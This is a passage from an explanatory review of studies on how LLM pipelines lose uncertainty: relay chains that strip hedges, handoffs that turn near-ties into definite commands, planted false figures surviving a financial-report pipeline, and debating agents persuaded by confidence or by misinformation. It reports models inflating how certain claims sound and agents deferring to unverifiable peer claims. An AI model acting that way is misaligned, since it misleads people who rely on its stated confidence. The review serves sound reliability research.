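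The size of the loss can be put in the terms used earlier for discrimination. By the end, the five texts that began as more assertive scored only 0.25 points above the other five, down from 3.06. The remaining gap was 0.45 standard deviations. If the scores follow a roughly normal distribution, someone who compared one relayed text from each group could pick the originally more assertive one about 62% of the time:

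$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.45}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.62,$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This figure is an AUROC for how strongly the source worded a claim, not for whether the claim was true.

Convergence is therefore harder to repair than inflation. Uniform inflation keeps the claims in the right order, so a receiver who knew the amount of inflation could subtract it. Once strong and weak claims have nearly the same wording, no later correction can separate them.

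Firm statements can also lose force they should keep. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) gives the example of a rule that a security review must approve a document before anyone sends it outside the company. After a handoff between agents, the missing approval is still in the record, but no longer as something the next agent must resolve before sending the document.

Ghafouri and Ferrara note that the most assertive texts moved further than the most hedged ones, and take this as a sign of an implicit norm against overclaiming. A simpler explanation is that the assertive texts started further from 4.4. The highest score began 2.8 points above it, and the lowest began 2.0 points below. All ten texts also concern the same subject, so the study doesn't show that claims about other subjects, such as contract law, would settle at the same level.

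### Disagreement and emotion

A claim can also look better supported when the text no longer mentions the people who dispute it. In the third study, the starting text presented three views on how organisations should handle personal data. After 100 calls, an average of 0.91 of the three views remained. The share of texts acknowledging that every option involves trade-offs fell from 100% to 59%. The version shown to human readers replaced views that people hold with a numbered list of things to balance.

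The fourth study put four arguments about a policy into one text. The two that the researchers had classed as more persuasive kept 25% of their key phrases on average, and the other two kept 14%. Competition for space caused much of the difference. The argument that denser housing reduces emissions kept 34% of its phrases when relayed alone but 14% when relayed with the other three. Arguments for and against the policies survived about equally well, so the chains showed no consistent political bias.

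In the last study, which followed emotions in posts about changing jobs, the final instruction had a larger effect than the previous 100 calls. After those 100 calls, 96% of the anxious posts still read as anxious. After one more call, which rewrote them for a human reader, only 27% did, and 55% read as hopeful.

### What human readers made of the relayed texts

Ghafouri and Ferrara recruited about 200 people for each type of content through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants. Some read the originals and others read versions that had gone through the 100 calls and the final rewrite. For the sweetener study, each person read a hedged text and an assertive one and rated both from 1 to 7.

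| Rating | Hedged, original | Hedged, relayed | Assertive, original | Assertive, relayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author is credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| I trust the information | 3.56 | 4.30 | 3.19 | 4.36 |
| The text is convincing | 3.28 | 4.32 | 3.62 | 4.15 |
| The level of confidence is appropriate | 3.72 | 4.74 | 3.65 | 4.41 |

All eight increases were statistically significant, but not all of them represent unearned trust. It is sensible to trust the relayed version of the assertive text more than the original. The original calls its claims "irrefutable fact", while the relayed version is one sentence saying that people use sweeteners to help reduce calories and manage weight.

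The hedged text is the more worrying case. The original says that preferences "might simply shift elsewhere" and mentions only scattered observations. The relayed version says that the calorie savings are "typically offset by compensatory eating habits later in the day" and attributes its message to recent research, though it still calls the overall effect inconclusive. Readers trusted the relayed version more, after its central claim had gained a mechanism, a frequency and a better-sounding source.

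It is unclear how much of the increase comes from relaying, because the researchers wrote both originals to sit near the ends of a scale, and readers rated both below the midpoint for credibility. An ordinary paragraph about sweeteners might have scored as well as the relayed versions. Readers also saw only one relayed version of each text. They rated these versions higher but were no more willing to use sweeteners.

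Factual recall fell from 81% for readers of the original library article to 42% for readers of the relayed one, largely because the relayed article no longer contained the answers to two of the four questions, on the number of new jobs and the name of the councilman. On the other two questions, its readers scored 78% and 88%, so they remembered what was on the page about as well as readers of the original did.

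These readers also rated the relayed article lower on whether it gave them enough information to form an opinion, at 2.86 against 3.49. In the fourth study, ratings for presenting both sides fairly fell from 6.46 to 4.46. Credibility rose only for the sweetener texts, and recall fell only for the library article, so the experiment does not establish that people trust the same text more while learning less from it, although the paper's conclusion combines the two findings.

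### Do other models do the same?

Few pipelines pass a text through 100 model calls. That hardly matters for the finding on hedges, since half the loss comes at the first step. It matters more for the finding on convergence. The researchers scored assertiveness only at every tenth call, so their results don't show how far strong and weak claims converge over two or three handoffs. Real pipelines also mix models, while these chains used only one. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), a study of repeated translation, found that adding more languages or models to a chain often increased the distortion.

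The closest replication covers five models and much shorter chains. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked the models to rewrite 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judged which version of each sentence sounded more certain, comparing every pair twice, in opposite orders. In a check with 129 people, its judgments matched the group's average more closely than a typical person's did, though the people often disagreed with one another.

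Even a plain paraphrase changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the scientific sentences and 24% to 38% of the radiology sentences, depending on the model. Compression cannot be the only cause, since a paraphrase need not shorten the text and the researchers found that differences in length did not fully explain the shifts.

As in the sweetener study, the changes went in both directions. Four of the five models raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain scientific sentences and lowered it for 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. Overall, though, most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Llama 3.3 was an exception, raising and lowering certainty about equally often on science and lowering it more often than it raised it on radiology.

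Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times. On scientific sentences, nearly all the change in certainty came with the first paraphrase. On radiology sentences, the change kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share it had lowered stayed flat. This looks more like a steady rise than convergence. However, the researchers chose half of the radiology sentences because they contained hedges, which left more room for certainty to rise.

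Larger models still had the problem. When rewriting findings as news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of sentences, compared with 75% for the smaller Haiku. GPT-5.4 changed 46%, about the same as its smallest version, but only a third of its changes made the text more certain. So models can change certainty about equally often but in different directions.

Belem and colleagues found almost no relation in their scientific sentences between a model's agreement with a claim and the way it changed the claim's certainty. The model's changes to the confidence of the sweetener texts may therefore have little to do with its own view of sweeteners. Belem and colleagues suggest that models may have learned the habits of each genre, such as the confident verbs of science journalism.

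People distort messages too. *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019) found that when people summarised one another's summaries of research papers, they lost information, especially about the studies' outcomes and conclusions. For the findings used by Belem and colleagues, news versions written by journalists differed in certainty from the source in 24% of cases, compared with 44% to 75% for the models' versions. The journalists were not doing the same task under the same conditions, so the comparison is only rough.

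### How much depends on the instruction

The relay experiment's request for "the important parts" encourages each call to leave something out. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) instead had each call pass on a complete work brief containing 12 facts, such as owners, deadlines and prohibitions. After six calls, DeepSeek-v4-flash had kept at least 97% of the facts in all five formats tested, including ordinary prose. A much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept between 61% and 82%.

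A capable model told to pass on everything can therefore avoid severe loss of facts. But a faithful relay also preserves errors. When Zeng planted a wrong name in the small model's chains after the third call, 83% to 100% of the chains still contained it after the sixth, depending on the format. Zeng did not test hedges, but a relay that preserves everything will also preserve an upstream model's overconfidence.

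A prompt can also make a relay look too reliable. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns that telling agents to relay a message "as accurately as possible" may artificially increase how much of it survives. Neither instruction is neutral, since a developer who wants a short summary will write something like Ghafouri and Ferrara's prompt, and one who wants a complete handoff will write something like Zeng's.

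Explicitly asking a model to preserve doubt helps only partly. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, instructions to preserve the meaning and avoid unsupported content reduced the number of changes, but the remaining changes still leaned toward certainty. Adding an instruction to preserve the level of certainty roughly balanced increases and decreases. About 40% of the rewritten sentences still differed in certainty from the original, down from 51% for paraphrases and 64% for news. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) found that a general request for faithful summaries could make models more likely to state findings too broadly.

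Even a single handoff can change how certain a finding sounds. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, had three models summarise 1,200 clinical documents for another clinician. When a summary mentioned a finding from the source, it kept the original level of certainty only 43% to 46% of the time, and it presented 38% to 42% of the findings as definite. An instruction to preserve hedges, along with other safeguards, raised the share that kept their original certainty to 56–63% and lowered the share presented as definite to 24–29%. Rewrites for patients kept the original certainty less often, at most 48% of the time even with the instruction.

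These figures cover firm negatives as well as hedges. About 35% of the statements tracked were firm negatives, such as "no evidence of" a disease. The software that extracted the statements was right about 82% of the time. In a separate test, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly identified the level of certainty in 78% of cases when asked directly, well above the share it preserved when summarising. This suggests that failure to recognise doubt is not the main problem.

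How a doubt is written also affects whether it is preserved. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) studied agents' memory systems, which shorten notes before storing them. Kwon wrote each of 60 claims in two ways, with the source and certainty either in brackets after the claim or on separate labelled lines. A model then compressed eight notes into 25 or 12 words, and another model call judged whether the stored text still presented the claim as qualified.

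| Model and claims | Doubt kept, brackets | Doubt kept, labelled lines |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, original 60 claims | 14% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, original 60 claims | 41% | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 60 new claims | 13% | 29% |

Kwon published the prediction for the last row before running the test. With the 25-word limit, Haiku stored 28% of the bracketed claims as bare facts, but 11% of the labelled ones. Lengthening the note without stating the doubt more plainly did not help, but full sentences such as "This came from sales. It is unconfirmed." did about as well as labels. The advantage over brackets was small when the model could write more.

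Labels worked badly for some claims whose sources disagreed. If the sales team names one office as responsible for a client and the account plan names another, a single source field has to hold both. The disagreement is then compressed again into the kind of short phrase that summaries tend to drop.

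## Uncertain decisions handed to the next component

Many handoffs, unlike a note or summary, have no room for a hedge. An agent that books flights sends the booking system a date and a flight number, and an agent that needs a fact sends a search engine a query. In their paper on confidence laundering, Shi and colleagues argue that doubt disappears at such points because the receiving program accepts only a finished decision.

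### How a near-tie becomes a definite choice

Suppose a purchasing agent gets the instruction "cancel the Northgate contract", and the database holds two Northgate contracts, numbered 4471 and 4417. The model behind the agent assigns a probability to each number before it writes one. The cancellation program accepts only one number, so the agent sends the more probable one.

| Situation | Probability of 4471 | Probability of 4417 | Command sent |
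|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | 51% | 49% | Cancel 4471 |
| Clear choice | 99% | 1% | Cancel 4471 |

The cancellation program receives the same command in both situations. In the notation of Shi and colleagues, π is the model's distribution over possible outputs and Φ is the interface that turns a distribution into a single output. The interface is many-to-one, because different distributions can produce the same result:

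$$\pi_1 \neq \pi_2, \quad \text{but} \quad \Phi(\pi_1) = \Phi(\pi_2).$$

If the program has only the command, it cannot detect the difference in risk between the two situations. Any test *g* that it applies to the command has the same input in both, so it must return the same answer.

Shi and colleagues suggest entropy as a rough measure of the loss. Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when the options are equally likely:

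$$H(\pi) = -\sum_{y} \pi(y) \log_2 \pi(y).$$

The near-tie has an entropy of almost exactly 1 bit, and the clear choice has 0.08 bits. The command has zero entropy in both cases, so the handoff removes about twelve times as much information from the near-tie, where it would have been most useful to the receiver.

The loss makes checking less efficient over many commands. As with the contract dates that all had the same confidence, a clerk who can recheck only some of the cancellations has to pick at random instead of starting with the near-ties.

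With more than two options, an agent can send a command that is more likely wrong than right. Shi and colleagues give the example of a search query that is chosen because it has a probability of 36%, against 34% and 30% for two alternatives. The search engine processes it exactly as it would a query with a probability of 95%.

The argument is sound, but it applies only to a receiver that gets nothing but the output. A cancellation program that could also read the instruction and the list of suppliers might detect that there are two Northgates. A near-tie is also not always a risk, since a model may split its probability between two search queries that would return the same pages. The distribution may also be wrong. GPT-4o's raw token probabilities were far too extreme in the abstention experiment described earlier, so a 99/1 split does not guarantee that the model's preferred option has a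 99% chance of being right.

An output can also omit uncertainty when every statement in it is true. In another of the paper's examples, an agent has to find out where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The search results name two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. The agent's summary for the next component mentions only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany, so that component has no sign that the question could also have meant Howard.

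### Four things to pass on

Shi and colleagues propose sending each output with a "carrier" that preserves the uncertainty behind it, such as a confidence score or a written note. They favour latent uncertainty, which comes from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes text.

To compare these carriers, the researchers had Qwen-1.5B, a very small open model, answer questions from HotpotQA, most of which require combining facts from several sources. The model wrote a search query, received titles and snippets from a web search service, and answered from those. It did this 20 times for each question. The researchers then grouped answers with the same meaning and computed the entropy of the groups, scaled so that 20 matching answers score 0 and 20 different ones score 1. They classed questions with widely scattered answers as high-uncertainty.

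A separate predictor then had to tell the high-uncertainty questions from the others. It received the final answer in all four conditions and additional input in three of them.

| What the predictor received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and an uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a written description of the uncertainty | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and a signal from the hidden states | 0.874 | 89.3% |

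The answer alone did better than chance, so the output retains some trace of the doubt. Adding the hidden-state signal worked best, improving AUROC the most over the answer alone. But the written description achieved about two-thirds of that gain, and a developer can ask any model for one.

The accuracy column is less impressive than it looks. In a sample of 600 questions, the researchers classed 79% as high-uncertainty under a strict definition. If the comparison used the same definition, a predictor that labeled every question "high" would be right about 79% of the time. It would beat the score and match the written description, but it would gain no such advantage on AUROC.

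The score's poor result also shows only that this particular score lost a lot of information, not that any single number would. The researchers made the high and low labels by applying a threshold to a number, the entropy of the 20 answers. Passing on that number would have let the predictor separate the two groups almost perfectly.

Shi and colleagues also object that a single number leaves out the reason for the doubt, so the receiver can't tell from it how to resolve the doubt. This experiment does not test that objection, because the predictor only had to output "high" or "low".

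The labels also measure how much the model's answers varied, so a model that gave the same wrong answer 20 times would be labeled as having low uncertainty. The researchers did not test whether an agent that received the hidden-state signal made better decisions. A chart in the paper shows that several models became less overconfident downstream when they received an uncertainty signal, but the paper describes that test only in a caption.

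The work is a position paper that argues for a direction of research and uses experiments mainly as illustration. Its authors chose Qwen-1.5B because they expected it to be sure of some questions and unsure of others, but it gave about eight different answers per question on average. A stronger model would probably vary much less, which might change how the four carriers compare.

Sharing hidden states also has practical obstacles. Companies that sell access to closed models return text and sometimes token probabilities, but not hidden states. Even with open models, the receiving model needs a way to use the sender's internal numbers. Shi and colleagues suggest turning them into a handful of extra input vectors for the receiver, or copying part of the sender's internal memory directly. Both methods require the two models to be compatible. A simpler option is to train a small program to convert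 the hidden states into a risk score, but this again reduces them to a single number. A person inspecting the pipeline could not read the richer signals, so the researchers recommend adding a readable summary.

### Estimating the doubt again, or writing it down

The receiver can instead judge the output for itself. Shi and colleagues call this useful and often necessary, but point out that it starts after the information has been lost. A checker may detect that a search result is weak, but it cannot determine that the search query had scored just a couple of percentage points higher than two others.

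Their reply allows for a receiver that can check the evidence itself. If the cancellation program reads the original instruction and finds two Northgate contracts, the agent doesn't need to report that it was split 51/49. But the program is then repeating the agent's work, and most developers divide a task among components to avoid that repetition.

The other alternative is to annotate each output with a score or an explanation. Shi and colleagues accept this where the doubt is simple or easy to put into words, but they object that an annotation may leave out which part of the decision was fragile. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes a similar risk, that an uncertainty value gets passed on without its link to the thing it qualifies. If a single score of 60% covers a record's supplier, date and price, the receiver can't tell which field to check.

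Whether a number helps also depends on its accuracy. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) studied agents that each held different information about a shared maze. In some trials they shared only their preferred move, and in others they shared a probability for every possible move. Calibrated probabilities led to better decisions than preferred moves alone, but biased ones could lose that advantage. Correcting the bias afterwards consistently improved decisions.

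Even a perfectly calibrated probability can leave out information the receiver needs. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) examines when such reports are enough for a joint prediction. Suppose, for example, that two agents each see one of two coin tosses and must together say whether the coins match. Each agent correctly reports a 50% chance of a match. It would report the same whatever its coin showed, so the two reports together give no information about whether the coins match. If each agent had sent "heads" or "tails" instead, the answer would have been certain.

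### When an agent relays another agent's guess

Many systems have an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to subagents and passes on their replies. A developer might judge how reliable the final reply is by measuring the uncertainty of the orchestrator, which wrote it. *Lost in Communication*, presented at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested whether that measurement reflects a subagent's uncertainty.

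The researchers had an orchestrator relay a single subagent's reply and applied four standard uncertainty measures to both agents. They tested three open models on recalling facts, estimating magnitudes and using tools. The two agents' uncertainties correlated only weakly, even when the researchers held the relayed content fixed. They call this loss of the signal "vanishing uncertainty".

A weak correlation between the orchestrator's uncertainty and the subagent's is worse than a general drop in uncertainty. If the orchestrator's uncertainty were always half the subagent's, the correlation would be perfect, and the developer could recover the subagent's uncertainty by doubling the orchestrator's. When the correlation is weak, the developer can tell little from the orchestrator's uncertainty about which of the subagent's replies were doubtful.

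The likely explanation is that the two measurements concern different tasks. Suppose a subagent guesses that a town has 41,000 inhabitants, but would have said 35,000 or 50,000 on another attempt. The orchestrator only has to copy "41,000", so its token probabilities will be close to 100%, and it will write the same number every time if a researcher runs it 20 times on the same message. This certainty is justified for the copying, but it is not evidence of the town's population.

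One remedy is to calculate the inherited risk separately. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, estimate the chance *r* that an agent's output is wrong from three quantities: the chance *u* that the agent makes a mistake of its own, the chance *r*ₚ that an upstream message *p* is wrong, and the chance αₚ that the agent accepts the message if it is wrong. The output is right only if the agent avoids its own mistake and takes over none from upstream:

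$$r = 1 - (1-u)\prod_{p}(1-\alpha_p r_p).$$

Suppose the subagent's guess has a 40% chance of being wrong. The orchestrator has a 2% chance of making its own mistake, and it accepts 95% of wrong guesses. The formula gives an overall risk of error of 1 − 0.98 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.40), or about 39%, compared with 2% from the orchestrator's own mistakes alone. If the orchestrator rejected half of the wrong guesses, the overall risk would fall to about 22%.

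Liu and colleagues tested the formula on systems of four agents answering school mathematics problems, medical exam questions and programming tasks. In their main results, which cover three small open models, uncertainty estimates had a higher AUROC with the formula than without it in 52 of 54 comparisons. In a chain of Qwen3-8B agents answering medical questions, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.79 for estimates that the agents stated themselves. Most gains were much smaller, with an average of about 6%, and many of the improved scores on the mathematics problems were still below 0.65.

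The formula is only as accurate as its inputs. If the subagent states a 5% chance of error when the real chance is 40%, the formula still gives about 7% for the orchestrator. The agents also have to estimate how readily they themselves accept upstream messages. The formula treats mistakes from different upstream agents as independent, which would be wrong if two subagents had read the same faulty web page.

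### False figures in a financial report

Even if earlier steps don't pass on their uncertainty, later steps can still check the text for errors. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) tested how much harder a false figure becomes to detect as it moves through a pipeline.

Their pipeline has four agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. A Researcher extracts figures from a company's official filings, an Analyst calculates changes and ratios, a Writer turns the results into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a Reviewer checks the report for internal consistency. Each agent after the Researcher receives only the previous agent's text and never sees the filings.

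The paper illustrates the process with Boeing. The Researcher gives the cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, but the true figure is $63.1 billion. The Analyst uses the false figure to calculate a rise of 8.3%. The Writer reports "significant cost headwinds" and attributes the rise to supply chain disruption. The Reviewer finds the analysis well structured. None of the later components checks the figure against the filing. Singh and Pawar call the four stages a raw fact, a derived claim, a narrative and an invisible error.

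The experiment used 140 questions about real companies. The experimenters altered 346 figures in the Researcher's output before the Analyst received it, raising or lowering amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. GPT-4o then checked each stage's output for suspicious claims without access to the right answers, and a simple program compared the numbers with reference values.

| Output checked | Found by GPT-4o | Found by number matching | Found by either |
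|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

GPT-4o's detection rate fell by 21 points, and more than half of that drop came when the Analyst turned raw figures into calculations. A reader needs both of the original figures to check "a rise of 8.3%". The Reviewer's step made little difference.

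Some of the fall may have a harmless cause. In a later experiment with a similar pipeline and no checks, only 61% of the false figures were still in the final report. The 23.7% that Singh and Pawar describe as surviving undetected may therefore include some figures that the Writer left out, which can't be found but can't mislead anyone either. The paper also gives no false-alarm rate for GPT-4o, which matters because a checker that flags everything would find every error.

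The appendix contradicts the paper's claim that every false figure was detectable at the first stage. At least seven passed both checks there and were found only later. The experimenters also planted the errors after the Researcher agent had finished writing, so the experiment tests how well later checks can make up for a lack of expressed doubt, not whether that agent would have expressed any.

Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model and the stronger checker, caught 87% of the errors while they were still raw figures in the Researcher's output. Llama-3-70B caught 51%. Altered percentages were easier to catch than altered dollar amounts, which were often still plausible for a company of that size. Singh and Pawar project that Qwen's rate would fall to 60–65% by the last stage, but they measured it only at the first.

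### Checking after every step

In the last experiment, Singh and Pawar ran the agents on Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared a pipeline with no checks, one with a number-matching check at the end, and one with the same check after every handoff. In the third, the next agent received a note about each false figure the check found. The table shows the share of the 346 false figures that remained in the text.

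| Output | No checks | Check after every handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Analyst | 92.2% | 70.2% |
| Writer | 65.9% | 24.6% |
| Final report | 60.7% | 16.2% |

With a single check at the end, 58.4% remained. Singh and Pawar conclude that when a developer checks matters more than whether they check at all. Their design can't support that conclusion, because the final check couldn't correct anything. The small difference between 60.7% and 58.4% must come from chance variation between runs. A final check that could block a report or send it back might have done much better.

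The researchers also modelled the pipeline as a Markov process, in which the chance of moving to the next state depends only on the current one. They estimated the chance that a false figure gets past each check from the share that the check missed: 24.6% at the first, 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third. The chance of getting past all of them would then be

$$0.246 \times 0.483 \times 0.893 \approx 0.106.$$

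By this calculation, the three checks together should have caught 89.4% of the false figures, but they caught only 76.9%. The first check alone caught 75.4%, so the other two added just 1.5 percentage points. A figure that gets past one check is evidently much more likely than average to get past the next, perhaps because the matching program fails on its format each time. This violates the model's central assumption and makes its predictions for longer pipelines doubtful.

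The 89.3% also appears to overstate how hard it is to catch a false figure once it is part of a narrative, which the paper describes as almost impossible. Singh and Pawar appear to have divided by all 346 figures at every check, although only about a quarter of them were still in the Writer's text. Of the figures still present, the checks caught roughly 78%, 74% and 43%, so detection still becomes harder, but much less sharply.

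Singh and Pawar advise developers with limited resources to start with the first check, which is reasonable because a raw figure is the easiest thing to compare with a source. Yet after the first check had flagged three-quarters of the false figures, 70% of them were still in the Analyst's output. Their number dropped sharply only after the second check. The researchers never ran the pipeline with only the first check, so they can't say how much it would have achieved alone.

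In about a third of the cases where a false figure was caught, it disappeared from the report but the next agent did not replace it with the correct one, which left a gap. Even so, 69% of the reports with repeated checks contained none of the planted errors, compared with 19% of those without checks.

On a separate rating of internal consistency, however, reports with repeated checks scored lower than those with a check at the end. They averaged 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.44, although 80% of the reports checked at the end contained a false figure. The rater had no access to the right answers, so it could not penalise a consistent report for being wrong. The unchecked reports were produced in the same way as those that scored 4.44 but averaged 4.16, so that 0.28-point gap arose by chance. It is therefore unclear whether repeated checks lowered the quality of the writing at all.

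## Several models persuading and agreeing with one another

A developer who distrusts one model's answer can ask several models the same question. In multi-agent debate, each agent first answers alone, then reads the other agents' answers and arguments and may revise its own. After a few rounds, the group's answer is the one the agents have agreed on or the one most of them give. A downstream program usually receives only that answer, but sometimes it also receives the share of agents that supported it.

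Ten agents that give the same answer may provide far less evidence than ten independent answers would. Some may have switched to that answer because another agent stated it confidently, and agents that share a model or a source may be repeating a single judgement. In both cases, the group's confidence can rise without any new evidence about the question.

### Persuasion by stated confidence

In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi and Forkert (2026) had two open reasoning models, Qwen3 and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, debate 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One model answered and stated its confidence, and the other looked for flaws. If they disagreed, the exchange continued for up to four rounds.

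Both models changed their answers more often when the opponent was more confident. Vamosi and Forkert caution that the cause is unclear, because confident critiques may contain better arguments or the models may react to the confidence score itself. The experiment compared critiques as the models wrote them. Keeping a critique fixed and changing only its confidence score could separate these explanations.

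The confidence percentages were a poor indicator of whether an answer was correct. The first speaker was prompted to be confident, no stated confidence fell below 60%, and first answers had about the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

Confidence also grew during the exchange. Models often became more confident after switching to their opponent's answer, and criticism did not make them less confident when they kept their own. When the second model agreed immediately, it was very confident even if the first had been unsure. Some increase is reasonable, since agreement from another model is some evidence. But a program that reads only the last message gets no sign that the first model was unsure.

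On these questions, persuasion did more good than harm. Debate raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 78% to 87% and Qwen3's from 84% to 89%. In 577 cases, it corrected a wrong first answer that had a stated confidence above 90%. However, the study covers only one pair of models, and about 23% of DeepSeek-R1's debate messages had 100 characters or fewer, so Qwen3 often received hardly any argument.

### What makes a message persuasive

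Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, isolated several parts of a message that might influence its reader. They used three open models with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters each, and every debate was between three copies of the same model. They measured how likely an agent was to choose a disagreeing peer's answer relative to keeping its own.

For Qwen3.5-9B, showing only the peer's final answer typically multiplied this ratio by 1.8, while showing only the peer's reasoning multiplied it by 3.7. The reasoning therefore had more influence than the answer.

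The researchers also kept a message's text fixed and changed only the description of its source. The table shows their results, converted into the factor by which each change multiplied the ratio.

| Change to the description | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a poor track record to a strong one | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| From a member of the public to a professor | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
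| From another agent's message to the reader's own | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

The track record was only a phrase in the prompt that the agent could not check, yet it influenced all three models more than professional status did. A confidence score could plausibly also persuade by itself, although Batra and colleagues did not vary stated confidence.

To test when agents changed their minds, the researchers also interrupted agents that had just read their peers' messages and made them answer before writing any reasoning. Among agents that went on to change their answer, 49% to 65% already gave the new one when interrupted, depending on the model. When agents reconsidered without seeing any peers' messages, the figure was 13% to 35%. Much of the reasoning in a debate transcript may therefore justify a switch the agent had already made, so someone who reads three agreeing arguments can't assume that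 three agents reasoned their way to the conclusion.

### When one agent has false information

An agent can spread an error without being especially persuasive. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a false passage to one, two or all three agents in a debate. None was told to deceive the others. The questions tested common sense, moral judgement and factual knowledge. The three open models included Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B.

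When one agent was misinformed, the researchers counted how often uninformed agents adopted the answer of an agent they disagreed with. Uninformed agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer no more often than another uninformed agent's, and less often between the first two turns. The lower rate is partly because an uninformed agent that dissents is usually right.

The misinformed agent had more influence overall because it disagreed more often. It differed from a given peer in 50% to 93% of cases, compared with 7% to 39% for an uninformed agent. If agents gave in to 20% of disagreements regardless of the source, an agent that disagreed with a peer in 80 of 100 cases would change the peer's answer 16 times, while one that disagreed in 20 would change it four times. The group adopted the misinformed agent's answer more often when that agent spoke last (24% to 62% of cases) than when it spoke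 first (at most 17%).

These results are compatible with the finding on confident opponents, because Becker and colleagues did not measure stated confidence, and nothing in their design made the misinformed agent sound surer than the others. An agent can gain influence by sounding sure, by dissenting often or by having the last word.

The researchers tested whether discussion protected the group by comparing each debate with a majority vote among three separate answers, the same number of which were based on the false passage. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points worse. The misinformed agent was outnumbered in the vote, but in a debate it could persuade the others. With two or three misinformed agents, debate was often better than the vote, by up to 24 points when the debate ended with a vote.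 Even so, when all three agents were misinformed, debate scored 16 to 45 points below a single uninformed agent.

A one-sentence warning in the prompt that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points in groups where every model was misinformed and the answer was decided by vote. The warning did not significantly lower accuracy when the passage was true. An extra agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote did not help, perhaps because the others had already stated their solutions. Two model judges had confirmed that the misleading passages used in the debates were misleading, so ordinary errors would probably do less damage.

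### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a company wants to know whether a contract renews automatically, and before reading it considers "yes" and "no" equally likely. A source that is right 80% of the time says yes, so the odds in favour are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. If another source with the same accuracy also says yes, and its errors are independent, the odds multiply:

$$\frac{0.8}{0.2}\times\frac{0.8}{0.2}=16, \qquad \frac{16}{16+1}\approx 94\%.$$

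Now suppose that both sources copied their answer from the same summary. The second answer then adds no information, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 and the probability stays at 80%. A program that multiplies the odds anyway will report 94%, even though both percentages it received were accurate.

The same calculation is often easier with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because log-odds are added rather than multiplied. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) used this method, called log-odds pooling, to compute one confidence for the final answer of a two-agent debate. The paper tested 30 pairs of open models, six on each of five benchmarks. Two benchmarks involved identifying a writer's stance, and the other three involved answering college-level questions, answering yes-or-no questions and detecting hate speech.

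Each agent answered, read the other's reasoning once and answered again. The method kept an agent's revised answer only if the agent's confidence had risen by a set amount, and otherwise kept the original. It then added the log-odds of the two answers it had kept if they agreed, or took the difference if they disagreed.

The pooled confidence was too high, even though the researchers had calibrated each agent's confidence beforehand. They attribute this to correlated signals, since the agents had read each other's reasoning. Their correction multiplies the total by a discount *w*, fitted on questions with known answers. When the agents agree, the result is

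$$c=\sigma\bigl(w(\ell_1+\ell_2)\bigr),$$

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the agents' log-odds and σ converts log-odds back into a probability. For two agents at 80%, a discount of 1 gives 94%, as if they were independent. A discount of 0.5 gives 80%, as if one had copied the other.

The fitted discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. At that value, two agents that are each 80% confident give a pooled confidence of 86%, slightly closer to the figure for copying than to the one for independence. The discount lowered the calibration error from 0.100 to 0.055 when confidence came from token probabilities, and from 0.112 to 0.063 when the agents stated it.

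Correlation may not be the only cause, because keeping a revised answer only when its confidence has gone up also favours estimates that are too high. The same discount would offset that error too. The correction barely changes the order of the answers, since it shrinks all the log-odds by the same factor. It makes the average confidence more accurate but cannot identify which agreements are false.

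### Agreement with and without communication

In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the same agents with and without communication. They combined four open models with five styles of prompt to make 20 agents, then tested groups of them on five benchmarks. The agents either answered separately or communicated in one of four ways: debating, answering in a chain, reporting to a central agent, or passing answers up a tree. The researchers measured confidence as the share of agents that gave the most common answer.

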